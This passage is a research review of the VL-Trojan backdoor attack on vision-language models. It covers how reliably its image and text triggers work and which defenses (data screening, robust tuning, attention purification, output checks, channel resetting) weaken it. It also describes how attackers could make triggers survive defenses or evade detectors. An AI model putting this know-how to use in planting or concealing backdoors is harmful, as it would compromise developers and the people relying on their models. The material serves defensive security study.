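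The results for Qwen2.5-VL are also erratic. On COCO, VL-Trojan's success fell from 99.50% with one trigger to 57.50% with two and 0.05% with four, but on Flickr30K it rose from 4.00% with one to 49.95% with two. Making the noise fainter in the four-trigger test on Flickr30K first raised success from 40.75% to 52.45%, then cut it to 7.28%. Wang and colleagues report no repeated runs, and results that vary this much could change considerably with another random start.

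Most of the older attacks also did badly with one trigger on Qwen2.5-VL and Flickr30K. Blended succeeded 27.00% of the time. WaNet, which slightly warps the image, succeeded 94.40% of the time but made the model's ordinary captions much worse. GPT-4o rated them 30.40 out of 100, compared with 80.79 after VL-Trojan. MTAttack reached 93.60% with good captions, so image triggers can work in this setting. Wang and colleagues used the trigger settings from the VL-Trojan paper, and settings chosen for Qwen2.5-VL might have worked better.

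VL-Trojan's results on Qwen2.5-VL are much more consistent when the text trigger is included. In *BackdoorVLM*, the attack succeeded at least 98.1% of the time for four of the five aims, the exception being to replace cars with bananas.

### Changes in picture style and wording

Attackers usually have to prepare their examples without knowing what kinds of pictures and questions users will supply. In the domain-shift paper, Liang and colleagues examined what happens when the attacker's examples differ in kind from users' inputs. They cite VL-Trojan, which shares several authors with their paper, but did not include it among the ten existing attacks they compared. Their results therefore apply to VL-Trojan only as far as it resembles those attacks.

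In one test, an image generator redrew the LADD training pictures in an expressionist or a realist style. OpenFlamingo was then tuned on each set, with 5% of the pictures poisoned, and tested on ordinary COCO photographs. The Blended attack was almost unaffected, succeeding more than 98% of the time with both styles. The success rate of BadNets fell to 7.68% with the expressionist set and 14.32% with the realist one, but recovered to 87.56% and 44.50% respectively when 2% of the training pictures were originals. Most real datasets would contain at least some ordinary photographs.

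DualKey is the attack in the comparison most similar to VL-Trojan. It also combines a text trigger with a patch optimized on CLIP, although its patch is meant to make images resemble a banana. DualKey succeeded 97.36% of the time after training on expressionist images and 39.94% after training on realist ones. Liang and colleagues conclude that triggers carry over best when they are distinctive and don't depend on a particular model or dataset. VL-Trojan's patch depends on both, so a large change of style could well weaken it. VL-Trojan had strong results when Wang and colleagues moved from Flickr30K to COCO on LLaVA-1.5, but this is only weak evidence that it would survive such a change, because both datasets consist of ordinary photographs.

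Changes in wording weakened the attacks much less. When Liang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 lengthen or shorten the training questions, five of the six text triggers still succeeded at least 96.9% of the time on Flickr30K, according to the supplementary material. The sixth, which rewrote the whole question in the style of Shakespeare, succeeded 13.44% of the time with longer questions and 23.52% with shorter ones. Rewriting the training answers generally raised success rates. VL-Trojan's text trigger, a short string found by automated search, resembles the special-character triggers that held up best in these tests, so it would probably withstand rewording better than its patch would withstand a change of style.

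## Defenses proposed and tested

Liang and colleagues did not test any defenses in the preprint, but they suggest three in an appendix: detecting poisoned images by their unusual clustering, altering images with noise or transformations before tuning, and adding clean examples to the prompt. It is unclear whether they tested any in the journal version. Its reference list includes Anti-Backdoor Learning, sharpness-aware fine-tuning and a robust way of training CLIP, but researchers often cite defenses they haven't run. Other researchers have since tested several kinds of defense, mostly against other attacks.

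### Clean examples in the prompt

Liang and colleagues came close to testing the third suggestion in one of the preprint's experiments. They gave poisoned models zero to four clean, solved examples, followed by a photograph containing the trigger. The older attacks succeeded less often as the number of examples grew, but VL-Trojan's success rate stayed high.

Liang and colleagues think the clean examples draw the model's attention to what the picture shows. A few examples can outweigh an ordinary patch, but not VL-Trojan's, which changes the embedding much more. The researchers still propose a more elaborate system prompt, with detailed instructions and carefully chosen examples. They didn't test one, but their result is a reason not to rely on this defense against VL-Trojan.

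### Screening the training data

VL-Trojan's image trigger works by moving poisoned images away from clean ones and close to one another, which could also make them detectable. Liang and colleagues suggest calculating the cosine similarity between every pair of images in the dataset and flagging those that closely resemble at least one other. The developer then compares the flagged images with the rest and removes any that differ from most of the dataset. For LADD, this would take about 270 million comparisons, which is little work for a modern computer.

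The developer has the same encoder that the attacker designed the patch for, so the separation should be visible. This screening would probably miss an ordinary patch, which leaves images close to their originals. It could also raise false alarms, because a few scanned receipts in a collection of holiday photographs would form a tight, isolated group too.

Screening images is much less promising when the attacker has designed the image triggers on a surrogate encoder. The victim's encoder often doesn't separate images with these triggers from clean ones, so there may be no cluster to find, yet the attack still works once the text trigger is added. A developer would therefore also have to screen the instructions, perhaps by looking for unusual text embeddings.

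The poisoned responses may be easier to detect. Liang and colleagues built them from a template, so a search for repeated sentences could find dozens of near-identical answers paired with unrelated images. An attacker could vary the wording, but the preprint doesn't test how much that would weaken the attack.

In *Selective Channel Restoration for Backdoored Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe an existing screening method called BYE, which uses clustering and the model's attention (the weight it gives each part of its input) to look for suspicious training examples. They report no results for BYE against VL-Trojan.

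### Varying the inputs during training

The second suggestion, to add random noise or transformations, also follows from the encoder being frozen. Training usually goes through the data several times, and a frozen encoder produces the same embedding for a poisoned image each time. Random changes would make the embedding differ from one pass to the next, so the link between trigger and response would be harder to learn.

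In *Robust Anti-Backdoor Instruction Tuning in LVLMs*, Xun, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested a more elaborate version of this idea against seven attacks, including VL-Trojan. They tuned an Otter model, which has the same visual encoder as OpenFlamingo, and poisoned 1% of the data. Their defense, Robust Instruction Tuning, changes the training in two ways.

The first is to make an altered copy of each example. The defense shifts the image's colors or mirrors it, and drops words from the instruction or replaces them with synonyms. It then adds a penalty, averaged over the data:

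$$\lVert H(x) - H(x')\rVert^2 + \lVert W(t) - W(t')\rVert^2$$

Here *H* is the connecting modules' output for an image, *W* is the model's representation of the instruction's words, and $x'$ and $t'$ are the altered copies. The penalty is small when the model represents the original and the copy similarly. A model can achieve this by learning what pictures show, because a mirrored kite is still a kite. A trigger that depends on an exact pattern is harder to represent consistently across the two.

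The second change targets channels, the individual numbers that make up the model's internal features. Xun and colleagues found that some channels respond unusually strongly in poisoned models. Their defense keeps a running average of each channel's activity and masks the most active ones. At their preferred setting, it masks half of all channels.

With both changes, VL-Trojan's success rate fell from 99.1% to 0.44% on COCO and from 97.2% to 3.4% on Flickr30K. The COCO result is no higher than chance, since a model tuned on clean data scored 1.2% on the same test. On Flickr30K, the success rates of the other six attacks fell to 0.8% or less. Captions of clean Flickr30K photographs improved slightly, with the CIDEr score rising from 38.9 to 41.3.

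Xun and colleagues also tested the two parts separately against VL-Trojan on COCO.

| Training method | VL-Trojan's success | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tuning | 81.92% | 69.2 |
| Masking active channels | 7.96% | 74.8 |
| Varying the inputs | 3.28% | 67.1 |
| Both | 0.58% | 74.4 |

The 3.28% result is the best available evidence for the preprint's second suggestion, although the version that produced it also alters the text and adds a penalty. Masking alone was less reliable, with results from 1.10% to 24.58% depending on how slowly the running average changed. The setting that gave 1.10% also produced the worst captions. Xun and colleagues don't explain why ordinary tuning gives 81.92% here but 99.1% in their main test.

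This is not an independent test, because Siyuan Liang is an author of both this paper and VL-Trojan. Xun and colleagues also call VL-Trojan a video-based attack at one point, probably by mistake, since they describe it correctly elsewhere. More importantly, their main experiments don't include an attacker who knows about the defense. Such an attacker could mirror and recolor patches while designing them, and keep only one that still works.

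Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Patch-based Cross-view Regularized Framework for Backdoor Defense*, also vary the inputs during training, but with weaker results. They used OpenFlamingo, LADD and "banana" as the target word, as in the VL-Trojan preprint. They cite VL-Trojan but did not test it.

One proposed defense copies each training image and hides, scrambles or adds noise to a small region of the copy. As in Robust Instruction Tuning, a penalty keeps the model's internal features for the two versions similar. A second penalty pushes the model's predicted words for the two versions apart, because a backdoored model tends to give the same fixed answer to both. A third discourages overconfident predictions.

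On COCO with 5% of the data poisoned, the defense reduced the success rates of six attacks from between 96.7% and 98.9% to between 27.1% and 58.6%. The success rate of DualKey, the closest of the six to VL-Trojan, fell from 98.9% to 30.7%.

The two defenses' results differ partly because the tests differed in difficulty. Before any defense was applied, BadNets succeeded only 15.6% of the time on COCO in Xun and colleagues' test, but 98.9% of the time in Fang and colleagues' test. Difficulty can't explain the whole gap, because Blended began above 95% in both tests but fell to 0.9% with Robust Instruction Tuning and to 58.6% with the cross-view defense.

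The cross-view defense roughly doubles the computation needed for training, whereas Robust Instruction Tuning adds about 14% to the training time. The cross-view defense also lowered the clean model's CIDEr score on COCO from 98.9 to 89.4, perhaps because it pushes apart predictions that should stay the same, since the correct caption for a clean photograph rarely changes when a small region is hidden.

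### Checking inputs and answers in use

After tuning a model on poisoned data, a developer can no longer vary the training inputs but could still alter each image that users submit, in the hope of damaging any trigger. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models*, found that this often fails. They tested six attacks on LLaVA-1.5, but did not test VL-Trojan.

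On a question-answering test, the BadNets attack still succeeded 100% of the time after blurring and 82.81% of the time after a mix of mirroring, shrinking and rotation. The same mix worked better for captions, reducing BadNets' success on COCO from 99.22% to 31.25%. The Blended attack still succeeded 87.50% of the time on COCO under the same mix.

This seems to conflict with Xun and colleagues, who write that even slight changes to a trigger's position or color can greatly weaken an attack on a trained model. The poisoning rates may explain the difference. Zhang and colleagues poisoned half of their 3,000 training examples, and a model that has seen so many triggers may recognize damaged ones. Altering images during training can also stop the model from learning the link at all, whereas altering them afterward has to break a link it has already learned.

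Zhang and colleagues then looked at the model's attention instead of the pixels. LLaVA turns an image into a series of tokens and places them in the same sequence as the words of the prompt. Before writing each new token, the model divides its attention among them. The researchers measured the ratio

$$S = \frac{\sum_{j \in \text{image}} \alpha_j}{\sum_{j \in \text{prompt}} \alpha_j}$$

where $\alpha_j$ is the attention paid to token *j*. In the model's middle layers, image tokens normally receive much less attention than words. A trigger reverses this, and the extra attention goes to the parts of the image that contain it.

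The CleanSight defense records these ratios for 200 clean examples and flags any input whose ratios differ too much from them. It then makes the later layers ignore the image tokens that received unusually high attention. With this defense, the highest success rate across the six attacks and four datasets was 4.74%, and many were zero. The choice of tokens was essential, since BadNets still succeeded 100% of the time after the researchers removed 90% of the image tokens at random.

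CleanSight also worked when only 1% of the data, or about 30 examples, was poisoned, reducing the success rates of the three attacks tested to 2.7% or less. At 0.1%, none of the three attacks worked even without a defense. This is weak evidence about VL-Trojan, because 0.1% was three examples in these tests and 23 in the VL-Trojan preprint. Zhang and colleagues also trained backdoors to evade CleanSight, but none succeeded more than 7.4% of the time with the defense on.

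CleanSight may not stop VL-Trojan, for two reasons. First, it removes only image tokens, but *BackdoorVLM* found that VL-Trojan's text trigger worked almost as well alone as with the patch. Second, OpenFlamingo feeds images in through separate cross-attention layers, so image tokens and words don't compete for the same attention as they do in LLaVA. A developer would have to redesign CleanSight's attention ratio before using it on OpenFlamingo.

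The model's answers can also reveal a backdoor. Tran and Nguyen (2026) argue in *Phantasia* that researchers have greatly overestimated how well existing attacks on vision-language models avoid detection. They adapted two older defenses to show this, but did not test them on VL-Trojan.

The first defense, STRIP-P, mixes a suspicious image with clean images to make five altered versions and collects the model's answer to each. It then measures how much the answers vary in perplexity, a score for how unlikely a text is under a language model. Answers to a clean image change with the alterations, but a triggered image tends to produce the same planted answer every time. STRIP-P distinguished nearly all poisoned images from clean ones for two attacks, AnyDoor and ShadowCast.

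The second defense, ONION-R, repeatedly removes words that make an answer sound unnatural. It reduced the attack success rate from 98.2% to 1.8% for TrojVLM and from 93.2% to 2.9% for VLOOD.

STRIP-P seems better suited to VL-Trojan because the planted answer is always the same, but it would work only if the trigger survived the mixing. The method's results have also been uneven. In Fang and colleagues' comparison, BadNets still succeeded 88.5% of the time on Flickr30K with STRIP, from which Tran and Nguyen developed STRIP-P.

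ONION-R checks for odd words in the model's answer, so it would probably do little against the banana sentence, which is natural English throughout. The original ONION checks the user's prompt instead, so it might detect VL-Trojan's string of stray characters.

An attacker can also avoid fixed answers. Tran and Nguyen's own attack makes a triggered model answer a hidden question about the picture instead of the user's question. The answer is fluent and changes with the picture. ONION-R removed nothing from these answers, and STRIP-P failed whenever the hidden question called for the same kind of answer as the user's. But this attack requires control over the model's training, which VL-Trojan's attacker does not have.

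### Repairing a tuned model

Liu and colleagues found that the most obvious repair, training the poisoned model further on clean data, is unreliable. On COCO, it completely removed the Blended backdoor from LLaVA-1.5 but lowered BadNets' success rate only from 99.38% to 99.36%. Clean data contains no triggers, so the extra training may do little to change how the model responds to them.

They propose a different repair, Perturb-Select-Restore, for the layers that connect the visual encoder to the language model. It relies on their finding that small, deliberately harmful changes to these layers damage a backdoored model's answers to clean inputs more than a clean model's. The method applies such changes to the layers' output channels and uses 256 clean examples to learn which channels are most fragile. It then resets the most fragile 30% in each layer to their values before tuning.

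Liu and colleagues tested their repair against six attacks, not including VL-Trojan, on two models and two tasks. After the repair, none of the attacks succeeded more than 1.70% of the time. The table compares the repair on COCO with resetting the same number of channels at random.

| Attack | LLaVA-1.5, random | LLaVA-1.5, most fragile | Qwen3-VL, random | Qwen3-VL, most fragile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
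| BadNets | 0.66% | 0.84% | 53.52% | 0.90% |
| Blended | 1.82% | 1.54% | 16.40% | 1.70% |
| ISSBA | 20.62% | 0.00% | 38.32% | 0.00% |
| TrojVLM | 3.40% | 1.60% | 67.82% | 0.32% |
| VLOOD | 34.08% | 0.28% | 22.38% | 0.00% |
| WaNet | 16.92% | 0.56% | 47.58% | 0.04% |

Against BadNets and Blended on LLaVA-1.5, resetting randomly chosen channels worked about as well as resetting those the method selected, which means much of the benefit must come from undoing part of the tuning. The choice of channels mattered far more on Qwen3-VL. Resetting every channel removed the backdoor but also erased what the model had learned from tuning. Qwen3-VL's CIDEr score fell to 68.84, compared with at least 123 when the method reset only 30% of the channels.

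Liu and colleagues also tested an attacker who had full knowledge of the repair and trained the backdoor to survive it. The highest attack success rate after the repair was 2.94%.

A developer who tunes a public model could easily meet the method's requirements by keeping a copy of the original weights and checking a few hundred examples by hand. But all six attacks in the tests used image triggers, and the researchers trained only the connecting layers. The tuning in the VL-Trojan preprint also changes the model's word embeddings. If the model learned VL-Trojan's text trigger partly in those embeddings, resetting the connecting layers would leave that part of the backdoor in place.
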